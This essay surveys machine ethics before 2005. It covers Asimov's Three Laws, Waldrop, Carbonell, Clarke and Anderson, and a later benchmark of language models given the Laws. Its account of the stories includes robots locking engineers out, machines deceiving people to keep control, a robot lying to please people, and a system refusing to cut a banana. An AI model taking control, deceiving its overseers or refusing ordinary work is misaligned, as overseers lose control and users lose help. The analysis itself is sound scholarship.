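# Machine ethics before 2005: Asimov's Three Laws, Waldrop's call and the moral Turing test

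## The Three Laws of Robotics and the first call for a machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines moral principles that guide their own choices. Computer ethics, an older subject, mostly concerns what people do with computers, including questions such as whether a firm may sell its customers' records or who is responsible for a faulty program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* makes a similar distinction between AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and AI systems as subjects. Machine ethics falls under the second heading because it concerns ethics for the system itself. Researchers began to organise the field in 2005, but its central questions are older, and several first appeared in science fiction.

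In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe a household robot that watches over a woman in its care and promises to remind her when her favourite show is on. The watching seems to violate her privacy, and the promise may clash with a more important duty. Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher of the pair, distinguishes two ways to make such a robot behave well. The designer can decide beforehand what the robot must not do and build in those limits, for example by giving it no camera in the bedroom. The robot then behaves acceptably without holding any moral principle. Alternatively, the designer can give the robot a principle, such as that privacy yields only to serious danger, and let it work out what to do when the woman stops answering from behind a closed door. Anderson regards a machine that reasons from principles as the ultimate goal of the field. Such a machine could handle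 cases its designer never thought of and give its principle as the reason for what it did.

### Asimov's Laws and where they came from

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known attempt to write principles of this kind down, although he wrote them for stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, as long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two. (In 1985 Asimov put a Zeroth Law above all three, to protect humanity as a whole.)

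Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, dates the Laws to 1940, when Asimov worked them out with John W. Campbell, a science fiction writer and editor. They first appeared in "Runaround" (1942), Asimov's fourth robot story. Asimov had grown tired of a stock plot in which robots destroy the people who built them. Its models were Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Karel Čapek that made the word "robot" famous and ends with the robots wiping out humanity. Asimov did not think the dangers of knowledge were a reason to give it up. He wanted robots to be "machines designed by engineers", who build safeguards into dangerous machines.

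In Asimov's stories, engineers permanently build the Laws into the hardware of each robot's "positronic" brain, so that a robot cannot simply decide to break them. In this respect the Laws resemble Anderson's built-in limits. But the robot also has to judge what counts as harm, whether a remark was an order, and which Law applies, so it reasons from the Laws much as Anderson's other kind of machine would. The Laws therefore do not fit neatly into either of her categories.

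Asimov's influence went beyond fiction. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. Clarke accordingly treats the stories as thought experiments on a design. They work as such, but Asimov needed plots, and he wrote of his relief that the 61 words of the Laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying them. A writer in that position looks for situations where the rules break down, so the stories are good evidence that a certain failure can happen but not of how often it would.

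### "Runaround": a robot caught between two Laws

"Runaround" takes place on Mercury, where two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. Donovan casually tells a robot named Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool, without mentioning that their lives depend on it. Gases around the pool can corrode the robot, and because Speedy is an expensive model, its makers have made its Third Law drive to protect itself unusually strong. Speedy walks towards the pool until the danger outweighs the weak order, retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up circling the pool for hours, babbling as if drunk.

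Some numbers, invented for the purpose, make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant force of 2, and the danger pushes it away with a force of 18/d², where d is the distance to the pool. The robot stops where the forces are equal:

18/d² = 2, so d² = 9 and d = 3.

At a distance of 4, the danger repels the robot with a force of 1.125, less than the order's pull, so the robot moves closer. At a distance of 2, the repulsion rises to 4.5 and the robot backs away. It therefore keeps returning to a distance of 3. Both forces act along the line between the robot and the pool, so neither stops it from moving sideways, and it circles the pool.

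A stronger order shrinks the circle but, under this formula, never gets the robot to the selenium pool, because the push away from the pool grows without limit as the distance shrinks. An order with a force of 8, for example, balances the danger where 18/d² = 8, at a distance of 1.5. If the push levelled off at 10, an order of 11 would get the robot there. Powell and Donovan instead try to drive Speedy back to them by increasing the danger. They throw acid near the pool to produce more of the harmful gas, but the robot only retreats to a new balance. In the invented numbers, raising 18 to 32 while the order stays at 2 moves the circle out from 3 to 4.

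Powell finally solves the problem by bringing in the First Law. He walks out into the open sunlight, where the heat will kill him unless Speedy comes to fetch him. His danger pulls the robot away from the pool. Only an order with a force of 2 holds it near the pool, so any stronger outward pull would break the circle. Asimov makes the First Law far stronger than a casual order, and Speedy recovers and carries Powell to safety. The men then send it to a different pool with a firm order, and it returns with the selenium.

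Clarke likens the stand-off to Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves midway between two equal piles of hay. The comparison is slightly off, because a nudge would save the donkey by bringing it nearer to one pile, whereas Speedy would return to its balance point. If the robot moves out to 3.5, the push drops to about 1.5, so the order draws it back. One remedy Clarke proposes, that a deadlocked robot move a short distance in any direction and reassess, would therefore leave Speedy on its circle. A rule from Asimov's later novels, which Clarke also quotes, would do better. It has the robot pick one course at random and follow it without reconsidering.

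None of this could happen if Speedy obeyed the Laws as Asimov worded them. As worded, they form a strict ranking, in which a lower law counts only when every higher law is satisfied or does not apply. Speedy knows of no human in danger, so the First Law does not apply, and the Second Law requires it to fetch the selenium. Self-protection could then affect only what the order leaves open, such as which path to take. The robot would go all the way to the selenium whether the order had a force of 2 or of 8, because the Second Law covers casual orders too. The plot depends on Asimov treating the Laws as weights that can add up or cancel out.

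Asimov also treated the laws as varying in strength, rather than as a strict ranking, in other stories. In "Escape!", as the University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* recounts, the robot specialist Susan Calvin weakens the First Law so that a machine can design a faster-than-light ship, even though the journey briefly kills its pilots. In a later novel, robots on other worlds have a Third Law that is stronger relative to the Second than it is on Earth, so they question an order to destroy themselves and want a good reason for it.

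That last case suggests why an engineer might prefer weights. Under a strict ranking, as Clarke points out, a robot apparently has to destroy itself if a human tells it to, unless obedience would harm someone. Any passer-by could order an expensive machine to wreck itself. Weights let the robot resist a frivolous order and give way to a serious one, though they occasionally leave it going in circles. A strict ranking settles conflicts between one Law and another, but the robot can still deadlock when two people are in equal danger and it can reach only one, or when two people give contradictory orders of the same force. Those cases need a further rule.

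### Waldrop's question of responsibility

The science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop brought the idea into the AI literature with "A Question of Responsibility", an article drawn from his book *Man-Made Minds* and published in *AI Magazine* (vol. 8, no. 1, 1987). He suggested that people might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's Laws. This is the earliest known use of the phrase.

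Others asked similar questions. In a 1985 paper on empowering automatic decision-making systems, Henry Thompson connected the question of handing decisions to machines with general intelligence, responsibility and moral sensibility. In a 1986 essay, Michael Lachat compared building a person-like AI with medical experiments on human subjects, and asked whether such an AI could make moral decisions. In *Responsible Computers?*, Wilks (1985) argued that, on one coherent philosophical view, people could already ascribe human attributes to computers, and considered how blame, punishment and social obligations might then apply to the machines.

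Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values, assumptions and purposes whether or not their programmers mean them to. For example, a programmer who has the household robot watch its charge all day, so that it never misses a reminder, has ranked punctual reminders above privacy, perhaps without thinking about privacy. Such rankings matter more as machines grow more intelligent and take on more tasks. Waldrop concluded that people should think about them carefully and choose them openly.

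Waldrop's starting claim is hard to dispute, since any program that selects one action over another puts some outcomes ahead of others. His conclusion also follows, but it establishes only that people should choose a machine's values deliberately, which is less than the phrase "machine ethics" suggests. A designer could think hard about privacy and build in the right limits without giving the robot any concept of privacy. An argument that machines should reason from moral principles themselves needs a further premise, such as that no designer can foresee every situation.

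### Goal hierarchies

Waldrop suggested one way a machine might make ethical choices. He took the idea from the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell, whose model of "subjective understanding" let a program interpret events according to a particular person's goals. The program, POLITICS, read short accounts of international conflicts and answered questions about them. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) describes a run in which the program took the viewpoint of a conservative American policy maker and read a one-sentence report that the US Congress was expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty.

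POLITICS first inferred that approving the treaty meant voting for it, after which its terms would take effect. The main term, stored in memory, was that control of the Canal Zone would pass from the United States to Panama. The program then checked that change against its goal trees, which ranked each country's goals by importance. In the conservative model, the chief American goals were to contain communism and, as a means to that, to keep a strong national defence, while the chief Soviet goal was to dominate the world. Losing the canal would reduce American military strength and give the Soviet Union an opportunity. The program answered that the treaty was bad for the United States and that Congress should vote against it.

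The liberal model ranked the preservation of world peace first for both countries and put humanitarian goals above a strong defence. If the program is given the same sentence under this model, the canal still changes hands, but the lost military strength affects only a lesser goal, and there is no Soviet plan for world domination that could exploit it. The program would have little basis for opposing the treaty, though this is an inference from the goals that Carbonell lists. A liberal run that he prints concerns a different event, a vote by Congress to fund the Trident submarine. The program predicted that Russia would probably build more submarines, and it recommended negotiations to stop the arms race. Carbonell changed the program's advice by changing the goals and their order. The reasoning process was the same for both ideologies, and he found that about forty general strategies covered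 most conflicts.

Waldrop saw in this a hint of how a program could follow a hierarchy of ethical goals. It convincingly shows that a ranking of goals can guide a program's reasoning. It is less clear that values alone guided it, because the two models also differ on what the Soviet Union wants, which is a question of fact. A machine with an excellent moral hierarchy could still give terrible advice if it was wrong about other people's intentions.

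The hierarchies also raise again the choice between ranking and weighing. Carbonell counts a plan as more costly the higher the goal it violates, then adds the resources the plan would use. This is closer to Asimov's weights than to a strict ranking. He concedes that cost is difficult to define precisely. He also describes how an opponent who knows an agent's priorities can make it drop a lower goal by threatening a higher one. In his example, John and Bill are both courting Mary at a party. John telephones the host to say that Bill's house is on fire, and Bill rushes home. Powell frees Speedy in the same way, except that his danger is real. Anyone who can fake an emergency could use this tactic to manipulate a machine that always puts human safety first.

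Waldrop admitted that the structure was easy compared with "formulating precisely what those concepts ought to be". Carbonell's method illustrates the difficulty. For goals that can be partly achieved, he compared an initial value, a desired value and the value reached. An actor who wants to gain something fails if the result is no better than the start, succeeds if it matches the desired value, and partly succeeds if it falls in between. He applied this to Somalia's attempt to conquer the Ogaden region of Ethiopia, where an observer can see how much land each army holds. To treat fairness the same way, a programmer would need a scale for measuring it, and people who disagree about what is fair will mostly disagree about that scale.

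Waldrop still expected the attempt to be worthwhile. Trying to give computers intelligence had made people look harder at what intelligence is, and he thought that trying to build ethical machines would make them re-examine right and wrong, because for the first time they would be explaining themselves to something with no knowledge of them. "Runaround" lends this some support. The Three Laws seem clear in English, but anyone building the robot would have to decide how much weight to give its safety against a casual order. However, a programmer could also adjust that weight until the robot stopped circling, and might learn very little about morality from doing so.

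## Why Clarke and Anderson rejected the Three Laws

Roger Clarke and Susan Leigh Anderson both concluded that the Three Laws could not govern real robots. Clarke, an information technology consultant, argued in *IEEE Computer* (December 1993 and January 1994) that the Laws would not work. Anderson argued that they would be wrong even if they worked.

### Ambiguity, judgment and loss of control

Clarke begins with the ambiguity of language. In Asimov's "Risk", a robot ordered to pull a bar towards itself "firmly" bends the bar and ruins an important experiment, because it is far stronger than the person who chose the word. The terms of the First Law are even harder to define. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, which the First Law does not rule out, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. A designer could also define "human being" by skin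 colour or accent, and the robot could then attack everyone else without breaking the Law.

Real robots have raised a cruder version of the problem. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from the rescue robot research centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was avoiding heat sources, so it would presumably have avoided a hot stove too.

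Since definitions cannot settle every case, a robot has to use judgment. In "Robbie", Asimov's first robot story, the robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. Read literally, the First Law forbids both hurting her and leaving her there, so Robbie has to compare the two harms. That comparison is easy, but a robot might also have to weigh a likely small injury to one person against an unlikely grave one to another, or respond to a man who threatens to kill himself unless it hurts somebody else. The Laws contain no rule for these cases, and Asimov's robots do not handle them consistently. One robot tells a man that it must put his safety before anyone else's, while robots in a later story decide by the number of people at risk.

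A robot also needs knowledge to judge well. In *The Naked Sun*, a murderer tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. Neither robot knows that it is helping to poison someone. A character complains that the First Law really forbids only what a robot knows to be harmful.

Clarke also notes that robots that judge for themselves can deadlock, as Speedy does in "Runaround". An order to wait can disable them almost as completely. In "Robot Dreams", a robot has orders not to move, speak or hear until someone says its name, and Clarke points out that Asimov never settled whether the Laws still operate in that state. If they do not, a burglar could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait.

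The First Law also gives a robot that thinks it knows best a reason to overrule people. In "Reason", a robot on a space station shuts the engineers out of the control room because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can. In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that manage the world's economy deliberately make mistakes so that people keep believing they are needed. These machines take control or deceive people to prevent harm, not because they are malfunctioning.

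### Repairs and their side effects

Asimov's characters sometimes try to fix the Laws. In "Little Lost Robot", people have to work for short periods in fairly harmless radiation, and their robots keep "rescuing" them. Officials obtain robots with only half of the First Law, which may not injure anyone but need not prevent harm. The change undermines the half that remains. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a man, since this does not injure him if the robot intends to catch the weight in time. It could then decide not to catch it, since the modified Law allows inaction.

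Asimov added the Zeroth Law in *Robots and Empire* (1985). It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm, and it takes priority over the First Law. Under the original First Law, a robot would have to protect a single person even if that put the survival of humanity at risk. The Zeroth Law removes that requirement, but the robot has to make much harder predictions. One of Asimov's robots objects that the new law deals with "vague groups and probabilities".

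Suppose a robot estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a politician will start a war that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, so a robot that minimizes expected deaths would kill the politician. If the real chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death, and the robot has killed someone because of a bad estimate. The original First Law would have forbidden the killing whatever the robot believed about the war. The Zeroth Law therefore fixes a failure that should arise only in rare emergencies, but it also lets a robot kill whenever it wrongly believes there is one. Clarke also notes that this new duty leads the robots in the later novels to conclude that they must "shape" people, not just choose between them.

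Clarke then wrote down the rules that the stories rely on but do not state. His extended set starts with a meta-law that a robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the Laws. The Zeroth and First Laws come next. Below them, a robot must obey humans, then any robot that supervises it, and it must protect that supervising robot before itself. It must also carry out the duties its makers programmed it for, unless a higher law conflicts. A separate "Procreation Law" forbids it to help design or build any robot that is not subject to the Laws, since obeying the other Laws would not prevent this.

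Clarke did not think this longer list would work either. The meta-law alone needs a mechanism to check every action for a possible breach, and he doubted that the technology, or perhaps even logic, could supply one. He concluded that Asimov's stories had disproved their own premise that a set of rules could reliably constrain robots. He thought the Laws might still guide robot designers. He also wanted legislators to settle in advance who is liable for harm, and people to keep making any decisions that cannot be fully structured.

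His evidence does not fully support his general conclusion. Stories written to break the Laws can show that these Laws are unsafe, but not that every set of rules must fail. The argument from ambiguity applies more widely, since any rule in ordinary language needs interpretation, but some rules, such as an order to stay inside a fence, need very little. The poisoned milk example is hardly an objection to rules in general, because a robot without rules could not avoid a danger it did not know about either.

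### Making harm precise

One response to Clarke is to replace the vague word "harm" with conditions that a program can check. Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried this in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. They imagine a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files.

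Their main tool is a constraint called "dont-disturb". If W₀ is the world at the start and Wⱼ is the world after the plan's j-th action, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in every Wⱼ.

To protect files, C could be the condition that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The agent considers deleting paper.tex. The file exists at the start, so C is true of it, but deleting it would make C false unless a copy is on tape. The agent can copy the file to tape before deleting it, or look for another way to free up space. If there is no safe way, it must refuse the order.

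A weaker constraint, "restore", applies only at the end of the plan. For example, an agent may decompress a file to print it but should compress it again afterwards. "Dont-disturb" always takes priority over the user's order, which always takes priority over "restore". The agent will therefore refuse to destroy a file, but it will carry out an order even if it cannot undo the side effects afterwards.

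This rule set reliably constrains a program as long as the program's information about the world is correct. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result. The poisoned milk case violates the first two assumptions, because the second robot does not know what is in the glass and another robot has altered the milk. Someone must also list the conditions worth protecting. A road-mending robot with no constraint against oil slicks may leave oil on the highway.

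The constraints also cover only the half of the First Law that forbids causing harm, so an agent that does nothing always complies. Weld and Etzioni considered making agents prevent others from causing harm, as when a computer asks whether someone really wants to delete all their files. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. Worse, an agent with incomplete information might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

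### The Laws as instructions to a language model

A language model can now take the Laws as Asimov wrote them, with no translation into logic. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested how well this works. In the paper, a "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules placed at the start of a model's instructions.

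Their test, the ASIMOV benchmark, draws partly on ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change to a picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene. Other questions came from hospital injury reports and from dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people judged 1,140 of them. Models given a constitution had to say whether an instruction violated it, while those without one had to say whether the instruction was undesirable. The score is the share of answers that matched the human judgments.

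Sermanet and colleagues ran the test in two modes. In the adversary mode, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. Scores in that mode give a rough idea of how much guidance comes from the rules themselves. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
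| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal mode the Three Laws added only 1.5 percentage points, or about 17 answers in 1,140 if each counts equally. Even that may overstate their effect, because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question. With only "Do no harm" as its constitution, the model scored 86.3%, slightly higher than with the Laws. Most of the judgment evidently comes from the model itself, and the Laws do little more than prompt the model to use it.

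The 128 generated rules had much better adversary scores than the Three Laws, and their average over the two modes, 84.3%, was the highest in the study. But they run to nearly 300,000 characters, about 800 times the length of Asimov's text, and few people would read them through. Clarke had warned that workable laws would lose the simplicity that made the originals attractive.

The amendments also bear on his argument, because they show that repairing rules does not always make them worse. A language model generated a case that broke a rule, rewrote the rule to cover it, and repeated the process. For example, a robot surgeon under the First Law might refuse to operate because cutting a patient is an injury, so an amendment told it to minimise harm. Ten rounds of amendments lowered the Three Laws' scores in both modes, but five rounds raised the average score of a generated set of 32 rules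 from 68.7% to 80.6%.

All these scores measure how a model judges an instruction, not how a robot behaves. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because of a rule about being careful with fragile items. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found a wider gap with a later version of the benchmark. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. When asked to pick out objects in a picture within a stated limit, such as a maximum weight, models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Extra training on such limits helped. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, has since introduced a newer robot model that Google DeepMind presents as safer and more reliable.

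### Anderson's moral objection

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, written for a 2005 symposium, Anderson argues that building robots to follow the Three Laws would be wrong even if engineers overcame all these difficulties and the robots followed the laws perfectly. *AI & Society* published a revised version under the same title, online on 10 March 2007 and in print in April 2008.

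Anderson's example comes from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Andrew, a household robot, wins his freedom in court but goes on following the Laws. Some bullies order him to take off his clothes and then to dismantle himself. The Second Law makes him obey, even though doing so would destroy him. The First Law prevents him from fighting back, because he might injure the bullies. Only the arrival of a human friend saves him. Anderson takes the story as Asimov's own rejection of the Laws.

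She then argues that the Laws are unacceptable whether or not a robot like Andrew has moral standing. A being has moral standing if its interests must count when others decide how to act.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing. Jeremy Bentham based it on the capacity to suffer, and Immanuel Kant based it on self-consciousness. Michael Tooley argued that a being can have a right only if it can have an interest that the right would further, so a right to freedom requires the capacity to want to be free. Mary Anne Warren listed six characteristics of a person: sentience, emotion, reason, communication, self-awareness and moral agency.

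The Laws make Andrew a slave if he has moral standing, and he does well on nearly all of these tests for it. He quivers when he realises that he cannot protect himself, refers to himself as a robot when he asks a surgeon to operate on him, and tells a judge that he wishes for freedom. He shows little emotion until his death, but Anderson doubts that emotion should count for much, since it often leads people to act badly.

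That conclusion is convincing for Andrew because Asimov tells the reader what he feels. Anderson admits that it would be very hard to establish for a real robot, whose makers might have programmed it to talk about its feelings. The tests could also lead to different conclusions about the same robot. If its makers ensured that it never wanted freedom, it would have no right to freedom on Tooley's view, but Bentham's test would still protect it from the bullies if it could suffer.

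Anderson uses another of Kant's arguments to cover the possibility that Andrew has no moral standing. Kant thought people owe nothing directly to animals but should treat them well, because a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Anderson applies this to robots that look or behave like people. The Laws let the bullies abuse Andrew, and people who get used to abusing something so human may go on to abuse humans. In the story, the bullies turn on Andrew's rescuer and insult him. Under this argument, people need not treat robots as equals and may use them for their own ends, as Kant thought they may use animals, but they should not mistreat them.

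This half of the dilemma depends on the factual claim that abusing a robot makes people treat each other worse than they otherwise would. Anderson would need evidence for that claim, and a scene in a story cannot establish it. Asimov's bullies are already cruel when they meet Andrew, and the man they insult has just interrupted them. Cruel people may mistreat both robots and humans without either habit causing the other.

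Even if the claim is true, a smaller change than abandoning the Laws might be enough. The Second Law could exclude orders that damage a robot for no good reason. Andrew could then have ignored the bullies and walked away without harming anyone. People could also pass laws against abusing robots. Anderson concedes in a note to the journal version that the Three Laws, strictly speaking, give humans no permissions at all, though she thinks it natural to read them as allowing such treatment. Her objection is therefore a much stronger argument against an unlimited duty to obey than against ranked rules for robots in general.

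The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would avoid the dilemma at the design stage. "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) argues that robots are property whose makers choose their goals and desires, and that people should not build robots to which they would owe anything. On this view, the mistake in Andrew's case was to make a robot that could want its freedom. This answer is attractive if designers can tell which features would create moral standing, but Anderson's discussion suggests that they often could not. Kant's argument about cruelty would also remain, since it applies even to robots with no moral standing. That argument depends on robots' resemblance to people, so designers could weaken it by making robots less humanlike.

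### Advisors before agents

Anderson recommends that researchers start with programs that advise people on ethical decisions, and only later build machines that act on moral principles themselves. MedEthEx, an early advisory program she developed with Michael Anderson and Chris Armen, advises health care workers in a single type of situation.

She gives four practical reasons. An advisor can serve a small group of people in a few circumstances, which makes the task manageable. The public would probably accept an advisor more readily, because people would still make the decisions. An advisor can prompt its user for missing facts. And where experts in ethics disagree, it can report the disagreement and leave the choice to the user, whereas a machine acting alone would have to do nothing or choose arbitrarily.

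Anderson thinks a fifth reason is stronger. A machine that follows moral principles has to determine whether its own interests count. If someone orders it to walk into a fire to save a painting, whether it should obey may depend on whether its destruction would wrong anybody. A program that advises a nurse on whether to press a reluctant patient to take medicine does not have to settle that question, because its advice concerns only the nurse and the patient.

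This order of work is sensible, but it suits some tasks better than others. A nurse usually has time to consult a program and consider its advice. A household robot that hears a fall behind a closed door may have nobody to advise, and waiting for a human decision would itself be a choice to leave the person on the floor.

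## Which morality to build into an artificial moral agent

A robot that must act before anyone can advise it needs built-in moral principles, and somebody has to choose them. In "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked whether moral philosophy could supply principles that a computer can use. The title is adapted from Immanuel Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*.

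In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview, Allen traces the paper to a list of topics on which a leading AI researcher thought philosophers could help. One was how to make a machine behave ethically, and an AI journal had just invited Allen to write an article. He had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken graduate courses in AI, but he was not an ethicist, so he took his ideas to Varner, a colleague who was. Varner became a co-author. Allen started from the technical question of whether a computer could carry out a moral theory such as Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's.

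The paper introduced the term "artificial moral agent", or AMA, for a machine able to assess the moral effects of its actions and act accordingly. Such a machine need not be open to blame. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, point out that nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, but that this is little comfort to anyone a complex machine might hurt. They also describe how Allen, driving from Texas to California, tried to buy fuel with a credit card almost 2,000 miles from home, and the card company's computer flagged his account over the suspicious purchase. The program could estimate the risk of fraud but presumably not the harm to a driver stranded without fuel, and an AMA would have to consider both.

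Allen, Varner and Zinser named two obstacles to building an artificial moral agent. Ethicists disagree about which moral theory is correct, and a computer may be unable to apply any of the leading theories in the time available.

### Disagreement about theory

The disagreement extends to what makes an agent moral. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that a person who saves someone from drowning does the right thing even if he does it only in the hope of a reward. Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper who charges honest prices because honesty is good for business deserves no moral credit for it.

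Suppose an engineer wires a household robot's fall sensor to its telephone, so that it calls an ambulance whenever the woman in its care falls. Mill would say the robot does the right thing. A Kantian would deny that it acts morally at all, because it doesn't act from duty. A utilitarian AMA could therefore use any mechanism that reliably produces good results, while a Kantian one would need a particular kind of reasoning. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* describes a similar divide that still exists between philosophers who think moral agency requires only conduct that conforms to morality and those who think it also requires moral responsibility, which many tie to free will.

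Allen and his later co-authors put the question aside and aimed for machines that act "as if" they were moral agents. This goal is sensible for engineers but not neutral, because a standard based only on conduct fits Mill's ethics much better than Kant's.

Theories also disagree about what to do. Derek Leben draws on John Rawls to defend "maximin", the rule of choosing the act that leaves the worst-off person best off. A driverless car might have to choose between swerving, which would give two people injuries of severity 4 each, and braking, which would give one of them an injury of severity 6 and spare the other. A utilitarian would brake, because the total harm is 6 rather than 8. Under maximin the car should swerve, because the worst injury anyone suffers is then 4 instead of 6.

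A programmer who has chosen one family of moral theories still has to choose among its versions. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observe in *Which consequentialism?* that theories judging acts by their consequences leave many variables open, and that intuitions conflict about how to set them. For example, they have to decide whether the machine should maximise total or average happiness. Twenty people with a happiness of 3 each have a higher total than ten people with 5 each, but a lower average.

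Allen thinks philosophers exaggerate the disagreement because they are drawn to hard cases. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train. This agreement is a good reason to start building artificial moral agents for ordinary situations, but it does not help with hard cases like the car.

### Computing the best consequences

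The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines classic utilitarianism as the view that an act is right only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, for everyone, than any alternative open to the agent. A machine that applied this definition directly would have to list its options, predict all the consequences of each, and add up the results.

Suppose a robot has ten options at each step and looks ten steps ahead. It must then compare 10¹⁰, or ten billion, sequences of acts, which takes nearly three hours at a million sequences a second. Looking twenty steps ahead raises the number to 10²⁰ and the time to about three million years. These figures assume that each act has one certain result. If each act could have two results, the ten-step problem would grow to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible histories and take almost four months.

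Programmers can avoid much of this work when different sequences lead to the same situation. If the robot's world has only 1,000 possible situations, the program can start at the last step and work backwards, finding the best option for each situation at each step. That takes 10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000 evaluations instead of ten billion. Utilitarianism suits this shortcut because the past matters only through its effects on the future. Having made a promise does not in itself make it right to keep it. But the woman may be counting on the robot's promise, so a description of the situation has to include what she expects. Each yes-or-no fact added to the description can double the number of possible situations, so forty such facts are enough to distinguish about a trillion.

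The programmer must also decide how far ahead the robot should look. Suppose it can take the woman to a party or arrange a quiet evening at home. She enjoys the party but catches flu there, and later a friend she made that night begins to visit her. The running totals of good minus bad might be:

| Act | After the evening | After a week | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 5 | −3 | 4 |
| Quiet evening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

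Utilitarianism counts all consequences and sets no limit on how far ahead to look, so any cut-off is the programmer's own addition to the theory. The cut-off can change what a robot chooses. A robot deciding between a party and a quiet evening might choose the party if it looks ahead one evening, the quiet evening if it looks ahead a week, and the party again if it looks ahead a year. A still longer horizon might reverse the choice once more.

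The cut-off matters less if each period counts for less than the one before. If each counts for less than four ninths as much as the previous one, the party comes out best at all three horizons. But how much the future should count is itself a moral question, and few people would accept a carer robot that gave flu next week less than half the weight of flu tonight, as this setting requires.

### Computing Kant's test

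Kant's theory seems to need less computation because the machine does not have to calculate any totals. Under its central rule, the categorical imperative, an agent may act only on a maxim that it could also will everyone to follow. A maxim is the agent's own rule of action, including the purpose of the action. Thomas Powers's *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) describes how a machine might use one interpretation of this rule. The machine would test each maxim for consistency and classify the proposed act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Programmers could add background rules to strengthen the test.

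To apply the imperative, a machine has to state its own maxim and then model a world in which everyone follows it. Suppose the household robot considers the maxim "I will lie to a patient whenever a lie will get her to take her medicine." If every carer did this, patients would learn not to believe carers and the lies would stop working. The maxim would defeat its own purpose, so the imperative forbids the lie.

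That verdict depends on a prediction that patients would notice the lying and stop trusting their carers. If they never noticed, the maxim would pass. A machine applying Kant's test therefore still has to predict consequences. In one respect the prediction is harder than the one utilitarianism requires, because the robot has to work out the effects of everyone lying, which nobody has observed, as well as the effects of its own lie.

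A further problem is that a maxim can pass the test because it is worded narrowly. "I will lie about medicine to a patient named Ruth on a rainy Tuesday" would pass, since so few carers could ever act on it that patients would still trust them. When a person offers such a maxim, others can reply that the name and the weather are not really among his reasons. A robot's real reasons are harder to identify, because the same code may fit both the broad maxim and the narrow one. A designer could require the robot to record its reasons in a fixed form, but would then have decided in advance which details are morally relevant.

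Even the purely logical part of the test has limits. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine whether every set of statements in standard first-order logic is consistent or not. Programmers can use a simpler logic in which a program can always check consistency, but it may be too simple to describe how patients, carers and promises depend on one another. Allen was referring to both theories when he said in the interview that there is not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action, "actual or logical".

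### Learning and evolution

Another approach begins with conduct instead of a principle. Aristotle thought that people become virtuous through practice. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) suggests that a machine that learns by association might go through some form of moral education. Stenseke's doctoral dissertation, *How to build nice robots* (2025), proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition that starts from the virtues.

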